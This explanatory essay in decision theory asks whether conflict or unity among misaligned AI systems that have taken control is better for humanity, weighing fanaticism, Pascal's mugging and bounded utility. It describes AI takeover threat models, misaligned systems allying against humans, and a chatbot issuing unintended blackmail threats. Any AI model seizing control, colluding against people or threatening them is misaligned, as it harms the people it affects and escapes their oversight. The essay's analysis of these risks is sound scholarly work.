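# Is it fanatical to prefer conflict among AI systems for a slim chance of human recovery?

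## The choice between AI conflict and AI unity, stated in numbers

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of the people who build it, use it or live alongside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term roughly this way and gives the mild example of an early version of a leading chatbot that sometimes produced threats nobody intended, including a message to one user about blackmail and exposure. The larger worry is about future systems capable enough to take control of the world from people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that they would not have to be conscious to do so. It would be enough for them to be good at strategy and to pursue goals that no human wants.

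Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In its summary of the safety report, ASIS, an association of security professionals, says that some experts consider this implausible while others take it seriously. It also says that regaining control could be expensive or impossible.

Suppose several powerful AI systems, all misaligned, take control of humanity's future. Under AI unity, they coordinate or one prevails over the rest, so that they rule without serious fighting. Under AI conflict, systems of comparable power fight one another, and humans are exposed to the damage. Either could lead to human extinction or to subordinate survival, in which humanity stays alive but permanently lacks control of its future. There may also be some small chance of human recovery, in which people regain that control after AI systems have taken it.

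Should someone who cares about humanity's future prefer unity or conflict among AI systems? The question makes sense even if nobody gets to choose, just as a farmer can prefer rain to drought without controlling the weather. In practice, people may have some influence, since developers who train AI systems to cooperate with or distrust one another slightly change the odds of unity or conflict, whether they mean to or not.

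### Why AI systems might unite or fight

One route to AI unity is a quick victory. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model it using the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. If the average lag is 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, the leader is almost certain to win. If the average lag is 15 days and the attack time 30 days, with the same defence time, the rival's defences are ready on about day 18 and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 per cent.

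AI systems could also unite through a bargain. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person at any task) illustrates this with a story about two colonial powers and a native tribe. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so a member of the tribe offers to help one against the other. The scheme fails because the two powers talk to each other much more often than either talks to the tribe. The rival power learns of the offer and makes a better one. AI systems that can negotiate with one another faster and in more detail than with people could exclude people in the same way, even without any loyalty to one another.

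In *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, the leading company's system either takes over alone or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and splits the world with it, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026).

Still, peace is far from guaranteed. Systems whose goals conflict with human goals will probably have goals that conflict with each other's. A system that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to attack before that happens, and it has little reason to trust a rival's promise of restraint if nobody can enforce it.

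Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long and ineffectual warfare among AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty". But it is just possible that the same destruction would ruin the AI systems so thoroughly that surviving humans could take charge again. The probability of this is very uncertain, and the whole argument for preferring conflict depends on its being above zero.

### Who has argued for what

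Several authors prefer a world with many AI systems to a world with one. None of them defends war.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single ruling system would then have a one in ten chance of being friendly, while about a tenth of a large ruling population would be friendly, so humanity would almost always have some powerful advocates. They also argue that even where most systems are unfriendly, people might hold some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. If every system is misaligned, the first argument fails. The second still applies, but only while politics among AI systems continues, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that frequent, persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

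In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) assumes full misalignment, meaning that the AI systems in the model give no weight to human welfare. They do want what people produce. If several systems compete and people can move between them, a system that takes too much loses its producers, so each has a reason to hold back. A single ruler takes more, but if it is patient it leaves people enough to keep producing, because it lives off their output. Thompson therefore ranks rivalry above monopoly, though the benefit comes from people's freedom to leave, which a war could easily end.

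Wu's (2022) student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, also concludes that competition is better for humanity, but it defines competition so that no AI system can destroy or control another, which rules out a decisive war. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points to another advantage of many systems: people could learn from the failures of the early ones and build better successors. It also reports the more common opinion that many AI systems are worse than one because competition erodes whatever alignment they begin with.

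No one seems to have defended AI war on the grounds that it offers a minuscule chance of people regaining control, so the argument here is a reconstruction. It starts from the existing idea that rivalry among AI systems might give people an opening, then assumes that the chance of this is almost zero but that recovery would be valuable enough to make up for the low odds.

### The worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. They make the structure of the choice visible and are not estimates.

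| Outcome | Value | Chance under AI unity | Chance under AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Subordinate survival | s = 1 | 0.5 | 0.099999 |
| Human recovery | V = 10¹² | 0 | 0.000001 (10⁻⁶) |

Value here means how good an outcome is. Zero is just a starting point for the scale, and one unit is whatever good there is in people living on without control of their future. Recovery is worth a trillion units. How much good one unit represents is a large, separate question.

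A trillion is a high value for V, even if the recovered civilisation flourishes. If subordinate survival amounted to ten billion lives in all, a recovered future worth a trillion times more would hold 10²² lives of the same quality. Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a billion years would come to only 10¹⁷, so the figure assumes that people settle far beyond Earth. It also assumes something like totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, with no upper limit. Someone who thinks extra lives add less and less value would put V much lower.

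Unity gives a 50 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, compared with 10 per cent under conflict, but only conflict leaves any chance of recovery. Because each option is better on one outcome, choosing between them requires a rule for weighing the outcomes against each other.

The best-known rule is to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, illustrates it with two charities. The first saves one life for certain. The second has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, which makes ten lives in expectation, so the rule favours the second charity although it will most likely save nobody. Applied to the two AI futures, the rule gives:

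AI unity: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

AI conflict: (0.9 × 0) + (0.099999 × 1) + (10⁻⁶ × 10¹²) ≈ 1,000,000

Conflict's score is about two million times as high as unity's. Practically all of it comes from human recovery, which almost certainly will not happen. Without the recovery term, conflict scores about 0.1, far below unity.

### The break-even chance

The verdict does not depend on these exact figures. To see how much they can vary, let De be the rise in the risk of extinction when conflict replaces unity, and Dr the rise in the chance of recovery. In the example, De is 0.4 and Dr is 10⁻⁶. Since the probabilities add up to one, the chance of subordinate survival falls by De + Dr.

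Write u(x) for the weight that a person's decision rule gives to an outcome of value x. For someone who maximises expected value, u(x) is simply x. The advantage of conflict over unity is then

De × u(0) + Dr × u(V) − (De + Dr) × u(s),

which rearranges to

Dr × [u(V) − u(s)] − De × [u(s) − u(0)].

The first term is what conflict adds by sometimes turning subordinate survival into recovery. The second is what it costs by turning subordinate survival into extinction. So, as long as conflict does raise the risk of extinction, a person should prefer it when

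**Dr / De > [u(s) − u(0)] / [u(V) − u(s)].**

The left side is how much a war raises the chance of recovery for each unit of extinction risk it adds, which is a matter of fact or forecast, while the right side depends on values and attitude to risk. Two people can therefore agree entirely about what an AI war would do and still disagree about whether to prefer it.

If u equals value, the right-hand side is 1 / (10¹² − 1), or about 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the 0.4 rise in extinction risk gives a break-even chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, or four in ten trillion. Conflict has the higher expected value if it raises the chance of recovery by more than this. The example's one in a million is 2.5 million times the break-even chance. With the chance still at one in a million, conflict has the higher expected value as long as recovery is worth more than about 400,000 times as much as subordinate survival.

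Only the difference in the chance of recovery, Dr, counts. If unity also left people one chance in a million, Dr would be zero, and a war would increase the risk of extinction without making recovery more likely.

### Value and utility

Most decision theorists accept that a rational person maximises expected *utility*, which is a weaker rule than maximising expected value. Utility is also a number attached to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, but it may rise more slowly than value does. A person whose utility rises this way is cautious, because doubling the value of an outcome less than doubles its utility.

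If utility is the square root of value, recovery has a utility of a million instead of a trillion. Unity still scores 0.5 and conflict scores about 1.1, so conflict still scores higher, but by a factor of about two instead of millions.

A logarithm flattens much faster. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the value, extinction gets 0, subordinate survival about 0.3 and recovery 12. The break-even chance rises to about 1 per cent, so at a chance of one in a million, unity is clearly better. Caution can therefore reverse the verdict even for someone who takes the small probability into account and accepts that recovery would be a trillion times better. Neither function has an upper limit, and adding one, which would make the utility function bounded, is a further step.

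### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Worries about tiny chances of enormous goods go back to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the believer's reward is infinite if God exists. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward gives an infinite expected value, which outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) refines the arithmetic with a number system in which a small chance of an infinite reward still has infinite value, but far less than a guarantee of the same reward.

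An old reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward unbelief, so the infinities cancel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, removed the infinity in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the known universe to simulate and kill a finite number of people. That number takes only a few symbols to write but is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The victim surely gives the threat a tiny probability. The trouble, as Yudkowsky sees it, is that the number a short threat can name grows far faster than the threat's probability shrinks. The old reply doesn't clearly work here, because finite stakes this large would have to cancel exactly, and any leftover imbalance would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky left the problem open, though he would sooner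 doubt his own grasp of rationality than conclude that one should pay.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes Pascal an offer instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. He has already agreed that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, that his utility has no upper limit, and that he is not averse to risk. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

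Like Pascal's bet, the case for AI conflict accepts a probable loss for a remote chance of an enormous but finite gain. By expected value, it is a far better bet than Pascal's. Its chance of success is ten billion times larger, and its expected gain is 2.5 million times its expected loss, compared with 100 times for Pascal. But the potential loss is also far greater, because a war among AI systems adds 40 percentage points to the risk of human extinction, while Pascal stands to lose only a wallet.

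Whether the comparison counts against preferring conflict depends on what Pascal gets wrong. He may be misjudging the evidence. A stranger's word is a poor reason to believe in magical powers, and a mugger who can name any number has an incentive to name a large one. Early in the dialogue Pascal reasons this way himself, lowering his estimate of the chance of repayment when the mugger raises the promised sum to 20,000 livres. If this is his mistake, the comparison counts against conflict only if the one-in-a-million figure is equally baseless. Alternatively, Pascal's probabilities may be fine, and his mistake may be letting so small a chance outweigh a nearly certain loss. In that case, someone who prefers conflict for a remote chance of recovery may be making the same mistake, however good their forecasts are.

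### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and permissivism

Philosophers discuss the second diagnosis under the name of fanaticism, a technical term that has nothing to do with zeal. A safe bet offers a likely modest good, and a long shot offers a tiny chance of an enormous one. The standard statement comes from Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*:

- **Fanaticism.** For any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

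Maximising expected value leads straight to fanaticism if value has no upper limit, since any V greater than v/ε will do. When the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the prize merely has to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as good as the sure thing. The opposing view sets a limit:

- **Anti-fanaticism.** There is some sure good v and some probability ε such that no prize V, however large, makes a chance of ε or less worth giving up v.

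Both are claims about what a rational person must prefer, which leaves room for a third position:

- **Permissivism.** Rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences.

A permissivist can think that Pascal may rationally either keep his wallet or hand it over. Denying that fanaticism is rationally required is much weaker than claiming that it is irrational.

In the worked example, AI unity gives equal chances of survival and extinction, so no option guarantees a good outcome. The definitions therefore apply only if we read them a little more broadly, as claims about giving up a large increase in the probability of a modest good for a tiny increase in the probability of an enormous one.

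Even on that reading, preferring conflict in the example does not make a person fanatical. An anti-fanatic might refuse every trade below one in a billion and still accept this one at one in a million. A fanatic would keep accepting such trades as the chance shrinks to 10⁻³⁰ and then to 10⁻³⁰⁰, provided that the prize grows enough to compensate. A fanatic also need not prefer conflict here. The person with logarithmic utility is a fanatic by the definition, because a logarithm has no upper limit and so some prize is always big enough, but at one in a million a trillion is too small for that person.

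Few philosophers have embraced fanaticism. Wilkinson lists Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek as exceptions, and counts Bostrom as an opponent, reading the mugging as an attempt to show that fanaticism is absurd. Other opponents include Bradley Monton, who would ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough, and the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued for a ceiling on utility. Wilkinson observes that those who accept fanatical verdicts have mostly done so because they follow from expected value theory, and looks for reasons that would persuade someone who rejects that theory.

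## The case for accepting the long shot

Wilkinson starts from a choice between two charities, called Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that distributes bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Or the donor can give it to a charity that does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever. The research donation has a tiny chance of making the difference between infinitely many such lives and none.

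Someone who maximises expected value funds the research, even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people instead of one. The prize can be finite if it is a large enough number of lives. People who care about average rather than total welfare face the same result, provided that a life can be blissful for long enough.

Wilkinson's own first reaction is that this can't be right. Appealing to expected value theory will not persuade an opponent who accepts every figure in the worked example but refuses to multiply a trillion by one in a million. The fanatic needs to argue from premises that the opponent already believes.

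### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten happy years, which works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², a thousand with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only a tenth of one per cent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻²², and the person dies that night.

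*Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that the person could have stopped with a more than 99 per cent chance of ten billion happy years. The chance drops below a half only after about 690 swaps, and below one in a million after about 13,800. Because it falls so gradually, it is hard to find a swap that the person should have refused.

This spectrum argument moves from a sensible choice to an alarming one through many small steps. Its first premise, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, is that there is some fixed fraction r, less than one, such that for any chance p of a prize, a chance r × p of some sufficiently larger prize is better. In the devil's story, r is 0.999. The second premise is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If we start with a sure good and repeatedly multiply the probability by r, enlarging the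 prize enough each time, the probability eventually falls below any given level above zero. Transitivity then implies fanaticism, because the last prospect in the chain must be better than the first.

The premise requires that a cut of the same proportion in the chance of success is always worth accepting for a big enough prize. If the proportion could shrink, someone might accept a cut of a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth, and go on for ever without the chance falling below 89 per cent.

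The same chain can be applied to humanity's future, starting from secure subordinate survival, in which people certainly live on under AI rule. Suppose a future ten times as good were on offer in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. Most people who care about the long run would at least be tempted. But after about 13,800 such trades, extinction is all but certain, with a one-in-a-million chance of a magnificent future. That gamble has the same structure as the case for AI conflict, and each step towards it looked reasonable.

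But by then the value of the future on offer has grown to a 1 followed by about 13,800 zeros, while human recovery in the worked example is worth only a trillion. The argument establishes that some future is good enough to justify a one-in-a-million chance, but not that a future worth a trillion is. To reach a trillion in the same number of steps, each trade would have to offer a future just 0.2 per cent better for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of surviving. If there were twelve tenfold steps instead, each would cut the chance of surviving by about 68 per cent. Neither trade is as obviously worth taking as the one the devil offered.

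The person with logarithmic utility is a fanatic but still prefers unity at these odds. So even if the spectrum argument is sound, it does not settle the worked example. Preferring conflict there requires being closer to neutral about risk.

### Three ways out, all unpleasant

An opponent can also deny Minimal Tradeoffs. Wilkinson concedes that this has few drawbacks apart from clashing with intuition, and that some people will find the denial easier to believe than fanaticism.

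Beckstead and Thomas try to make refusing the long shot harder to defend. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives, and an opponent thinks this is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now suppose we alter the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. That seems a clear improvement, since the machine will nearly always save ten times as many people and at worst will save one fewer. We then alter it again, so that it saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand alterations, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, so the raffle now offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving that many people. If every alteration was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, which contradicts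 the opponent's view.

The opponent has to say that one of the alterations did not improve things. In that alteration, losing one more life in a one-in-a-thousand event would matter at least as much as saving ten times as many lives in an event 99 times as likely.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, their word for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. It may be timid, meaning that some slight fall in a prize's probability outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly we interpret "slight". Or it may violate transitivity.

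Few people choose the last option. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the money. That leaves recklessness and timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas find both hard to believe. For someone who would never give up secure subordinate survival for a tiny chance of recovery, timidity means turning down, at some link in the chain, an arbitrarily better future to avoid a one-in-a-thousand cut in probability.

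### Does the size of the stakes matter?

People may reasonably differ over whether to save one life for certain or take a 90 per cent chance of saving two. But whatever someone prefers here, it seems they should have the same preference between saving a thousand lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving two thousand. Under this principle, which Wilkinson calls Scale Independence (also known as Scale Consistency), multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number should not change which prospect is better.

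The principle would be false of money, because the thousandth dollar usually does a person less good than the first. But value already measures how good things are, so an extra unit cannot be worth less than any other. Wilkinson adds that totalism provides no natural unit of value, just as nature provides no special unit of length. A decision rule that treats a choice between 1 and 2 units differently from a choice between 1,000 and 2,000 must depend on some fact about the outcomes that the theory of value does not include.

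Anti-fanatics have trouble with Scale Independence. Suppose one of them would not exchange the secure survival of ten billion people for a one-in-a-million chance of any future, however good. They might still give up the secure survival of a village of a thousand for the same chance of a good enough future. If we multiply the village's population and the value of the prize by ten million and keep the odds the same, ten billion people are at stake. By Scale Independence the anti-fanatic should still gamble, which contradicts their refusal to risk ten billion people at those odds.

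The anti-fanatic can restore consistency by refusing to gamble the village too, or one person, or one happy minute of one person's life. Then no prize at one in a million, however large, is better than a sure good, however small. This implies that there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. Otherwise a series of trades, each giving up a little probability for a much larger prize, would lead from the sure good to a better long shot. So a minute of happiness at the higher probability would be no worse than galaxies of flourishing people at the lower one, even if the two probabilities differed only in the hundredth decimal place. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

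The weak point is Scale Independence, which even some fanatics reject. The person with logarithmic utility would take a 10 per cent chance of 10,000 units over one unit for certain. If all the amounts were multiplied by a million, the same person would take a million units for certain over a 10 per cent chance of ten billion. This does not seem irrational, since one can agree that ten billion units are ten thousand times as good as a million and still be less willing to gamble when there is more to lose. Wilkinson is right that units of value do not shrink in worth, but would need a further argument to show that a person's attitude to risk must ignore how many units are at stake.

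### A fair chance for each person

Another argument for fanaticism starts from individual people. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk imagines a volcano about to destroy two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. A rescue boat has time for only one trip. It is certain to reach the small island if sent there, but it can reach the large one only if the sea is calm, which has a one-in-three chance.

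Suppose the captain has lost the address book and doesn't know who is on which island. Each of the five people has a one-in-five chance of being the one on the small island, so heading there gives each a 3 in 15 chance of rescue. Each has a four-in-five chance of being on the large island, and the boat has a one-in-three chance of getting there, so heading for the large island gives each a 4 in 15 chance. The large island therefore seems the better choice, since it improves everyone's chances. If the captain then finds the address book, nothing important changes, because the captain learns which people the boat might save but the number of people stays the same.

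With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of calm sea, the same reasoning favours the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. However unlikely a calm sea is, the attempt is better if there are enough people on the large island. Each person prefers a better chance of staying alive, and nobody has to weigh a larger prize against a smaller probability for themselves. Kowalczyk therefore thinks the argument should appeal even to people who dislike risk, or who ignore very small probabilities in their own lives.

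The argument does not carry over directly to a war among AI systems. War lowers the chance of survival for everyone alive at the time, but it adds a chance that enormous numbers of future people will exist. The fanatic therefore needs a principle that covers people who may never be born. One such principle is Anteriority, on which two options are equally good if they give every possible person exactly the same chances of each kind of life, including no life at all.

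To see how this supports the long shot, take the secure subordinate survival of ten billion people as the sure thing. Imagine a million possible populations, none of which has any members in common with another. Each contains 11 billion people, whose lives are at least as good as life under AI rule. Now compare two lotteries:

- In the *one-population lottery*, a random draw picks one of the million populations, and those 11 billion people exist.
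- In the *jackpot lottery*, there is one chance in a million that all the populations exist together, 11 quadrillion people in all. Otherwise nobody exists.

The one-population lottery is better than subordinate survival because it is certain to produce more people with lives at least as good. Each possible person has the same one-in-a-million chance of living in both lotteries. Anteriority therefore implies that the lotteries are equally good, so the jackpot lottery is also better than subordinate survival. The same argument works with a billion populations, or 10¹⁰⁰, so the chance of the jackpot can be as small as we like.

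This argument is stronger than the devil's trades because it limits how big the prize has to be. At one chance in a million, a future with 1.1 million times as many good lives is enough. If the trillion in the worked example counts good lives, it is far more than enough.

The argument also requires readers to accept more. It assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which some people deny. Others will prefer the one-population lottery, in which humanity certainly continues, to the jackpot lottery, in which it almost certainly ends. Someone who wants a flourishing civilisation to exist, whoever belongs to it, has a reason to care about this difference, even though it does not affect any individual's chances.

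A fanatic can reply that nobody has grounds for complaint, since no possible person has worse prospects in the jackpot lottery. This reply assumes that the same merely possible person can exist in different imaginary futures. If there is no fact about whether an unborn person in one future is the same person as someone in another, there are no individual chances to compare, and Anteriority loses much of its appeal.

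### Utopia against one chance in a googol

A problem for all these arguments is that almost everyone recoils from what fanaticism requires in an extreme case. Suppose humanity could be certain of hundreds of millions of years of peace, justice and happiness. A fanatic has to give this up for a gamble that has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing something sufficiently better and otherwise ends all life immediately.

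Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. People seem to round small probabilities down to zero, even ones as large as 1 per cent.

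This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a one-in-a-million chance of human recovery is worth nothing. It is less helpful in the one-in-a-googol case. The jurors ignored a difference that they would presumably have taken into account if someone had pointed it out, but a person who understands how small one in a googol is, and has thought about how good the prize would be, may still refuse to give up utopia. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that such a person may be unable to imagine the prize, or may be influenced by practical doubts about trickery and faulty evidence that the case rules out. That may be so, but their explanation would be more convincing if the reluctance faded on reflection.

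Kowalczyk offers the fanatic a gentler reply. If a reliable expert estimates that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, the expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is better than saving one for certain. But even experts have a margin of error. If the estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so a rational fanatic would be unsure whether to donate. On this view, people are often right to hesitate over particular long shots even if fanaticism is true, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough.

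For AI conflict, the one-in-a-million figure is 2.5 million times the break-even chance. It would have to be too high by more than that factor to change the choice of someone who maximises expected value. But no expert has measured the chance that people would recover control after an AI war, and a made-up number could be that far off.

Bradley Monton instead objects that people live only once and may never see a long shot succeed, so they can't rely on the common defence that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This reply suits charitable donations better than an AI takeover, because humanity would probably face a war among AI systems at most once,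 with no later wars to even out its luck. A fanatic who wanted to rely on averaging would have to count similar gambles by civilisations elsewhere in the universe.

### Games that are better than all their results

In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if that takes n flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, and there are infinitely many, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore prefer playing the game to receiving any prize it can actually give.

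The problem remains even without expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game from fanaticism alone. They start with any good outcome, x₀. By fanaticism, some outcome x₁ is so good that a half chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. Some x₂ is so good that a quarter chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on without limit. Their game gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4 and, in general, xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The game is at least as good as having only the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. Since this is true for every n, the game is better than each of its possible results.

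That is peculiar. Suppose a fanatic owns two such games, played with separate coins. Whatever the result of the first game, the fanatic would trade it for a chance to play the second. Yet the two games are identical, so the second cannot have been better before either was played.

It can also lead a fanatic to do worse than necessary. Here are three games that pay out in happy lives:

| Game | Coin | Heads on flip 1 | Heads on flip 2 | Heads on flip 3 |
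|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | green | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Blue | blue | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Blue Plus | blue | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The payouts continue in the same pattern. A fanatic who maximises expected value must choose between Blue and Blue Plus. Anyone who picks Blue Plus will see its result and can then exchange it for Green, which will not have been played yet. The fanatic can predict that they would make the exchange, because Blue Plus will produce a finite number of lives and Green will look better than any finite number. Since Blue is better than Green, the fanatic picks Blue, and gets one life fewer than Blue Plus would have given, however the blue coin lands.

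Philosophers call this sort of trap a money pump. In the version in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the fanatic could keep a game for free but pays $50 to keep it, because otherwise they would later pay $100 to exchange its result for a slightly worse game.

A fanatic could try to avoid the loss by choosing Blue Plus and sticking to a plan to keep whatever it gives. But when the result arrives, the fanatic will sincerely and clear-headedly prefer Green, and it is not obvious why an earlier plan should override that preference. A fanatic might instead accept the loss and argue that, if good principles lead to fanaticism, a rational person in a game with infinitely many possible results will sometimes be unable to secure the best available plan, which is a misfortune rather than a mistake. This answer is respectable, but it gives up something that most people want from a theory of rationality.

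### From infinite games to a finite war

Infinite cases threaten the arguments for fanaticism as well as fanaticism itself. Kowalczyk describes an endless row of people in danger and two ways to help them:

| Probability | Plan A saves | Plan B saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | person 1 | person 2 |
| 2/9 | persons 1–2 | persons 3–4 |
| 4/27 | persons 1–4 | persons 5–8 |

The table goes on forever. Everyone has a better chance under plan A. Person 2, for instance, has a two-thirds chance under A and a one-third chance under B. A is therefore better by the reasoning about the islands. But the plans save equal numbers of people in every row of the table, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who survives. So the premises that favoured the large island contradict each other.

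Anteriority has the same problem. With infinitely many possible outcomes, it conflicts with another premise of the argument from the two lotteries, that one prospect is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better. Each possible person can have the same chances in two prospects even though one is certain to make the world better than it is now and the other is certain to make it worse. Suppose the possible futures form an endless list. In the better prospect, one group of people has good lives in one future, balanced by bad lives in futures further down the list. In the next future, another group has lives good enough to outweigh those bad ones, balanced by its own bad lives further down. The worse prospect swaps the good lives with the bad. If the list ended, there would be nowhere to put the last group's bad lives, and the construction would fail.

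The fanatic's natural reply is to limit the principles to finite cases, because infinity breaks many sensible rules. In an infinite hotel with every room full, the manager can make space for a new guest by asking everyone to move along by one room, but nobody concludes that this would work in an ordinary hotel. An opponent can answer that the reasons for caring about each person's chances never depended on the number of outcomes, so if those reasons lead to a contradiction somewhere, perhaps they were never as good as they seemed. *Tiny probabilities of great value* leaves this question open.

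The worked example has only three outcomes, so it does not involve an endless game. But nobody knows how large a recovered civilisation could become, and a fanatic who sets no upper limit might think that each doubling of its value is half as likely as the one before. Recovery would then be a St Petersburg game, and the fanatic would prefer a chance of it to the certainty of any particular future, including every future that recovery could bring.

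An anti-fanatic can prefer AI conflict at the stated odds without facing these problems. Suppose someone's utility equals value up to ten trillion units and then stops rising. They avoid the St Petersburg problem because no game can be worth more than ten trillion to them, but they evaluate the worked example exactly as someone who maximises expected value does.

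## The case for putting a limit on utility

Many decision theorists think a rational person's utility must level off somewhere, though their theory doesn't determine where. A ceiling of ten trillion units makes no difference when the best available outcome is worth one trillion. A person whose utility levels off sooner may prefer AI unity, even after fully accounting for the one-in-a-million chance of human recovery.

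### Why utility might have a ceiling

The idea of limiting utility began as a way to fix a problem raised by the St Petersburg game. Hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play the game for money, and the traditional explanation is that each extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer. Beckstead and Thomas credit Karl Menger with observing in 1934 that this explanation isn't enough, because if utility has no upper limit, someone can redesign the game with prizes big enough to make its expected utility infinite. A limit rules out every such game. The economist Robert Aumann, writing in 1977, was among those who objected more directly that without a limit, a remote chance can carry unlimited weight.

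Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the usual axioms of expected utility theory require a ceiling on utility if they apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. One axiom, Continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Without a ceiling, a gamble with infinitely many outcomes can have infinite expected utility. Such a gamble violates Continuity, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it has infinite expected utility. But the worked example has only three outcomes, and the axioms allow unlimited utility in choices with finitely many outcomes. They also give no reason to think that the ceiling is low enough to matter here.

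A limit on utility is different from a limit on value. Someone who limits value will say that human recovery is far less than a trillion times as good as subordinate survival. Beckstead and Thomas, like most utilitarians, doubt that the value of helping more people ever runs out. Someone who limits only utility can accept the trillion figure but deny that a one-in-a-trillion chance of recovery is therefore as good as certain subordinate survival. Russell (2021) warns in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that this distinction makes sense only if we can say how much better one outcome is than another without looking at the gambles people would accept. The worked example assumes that we can, for instance by counting lives.

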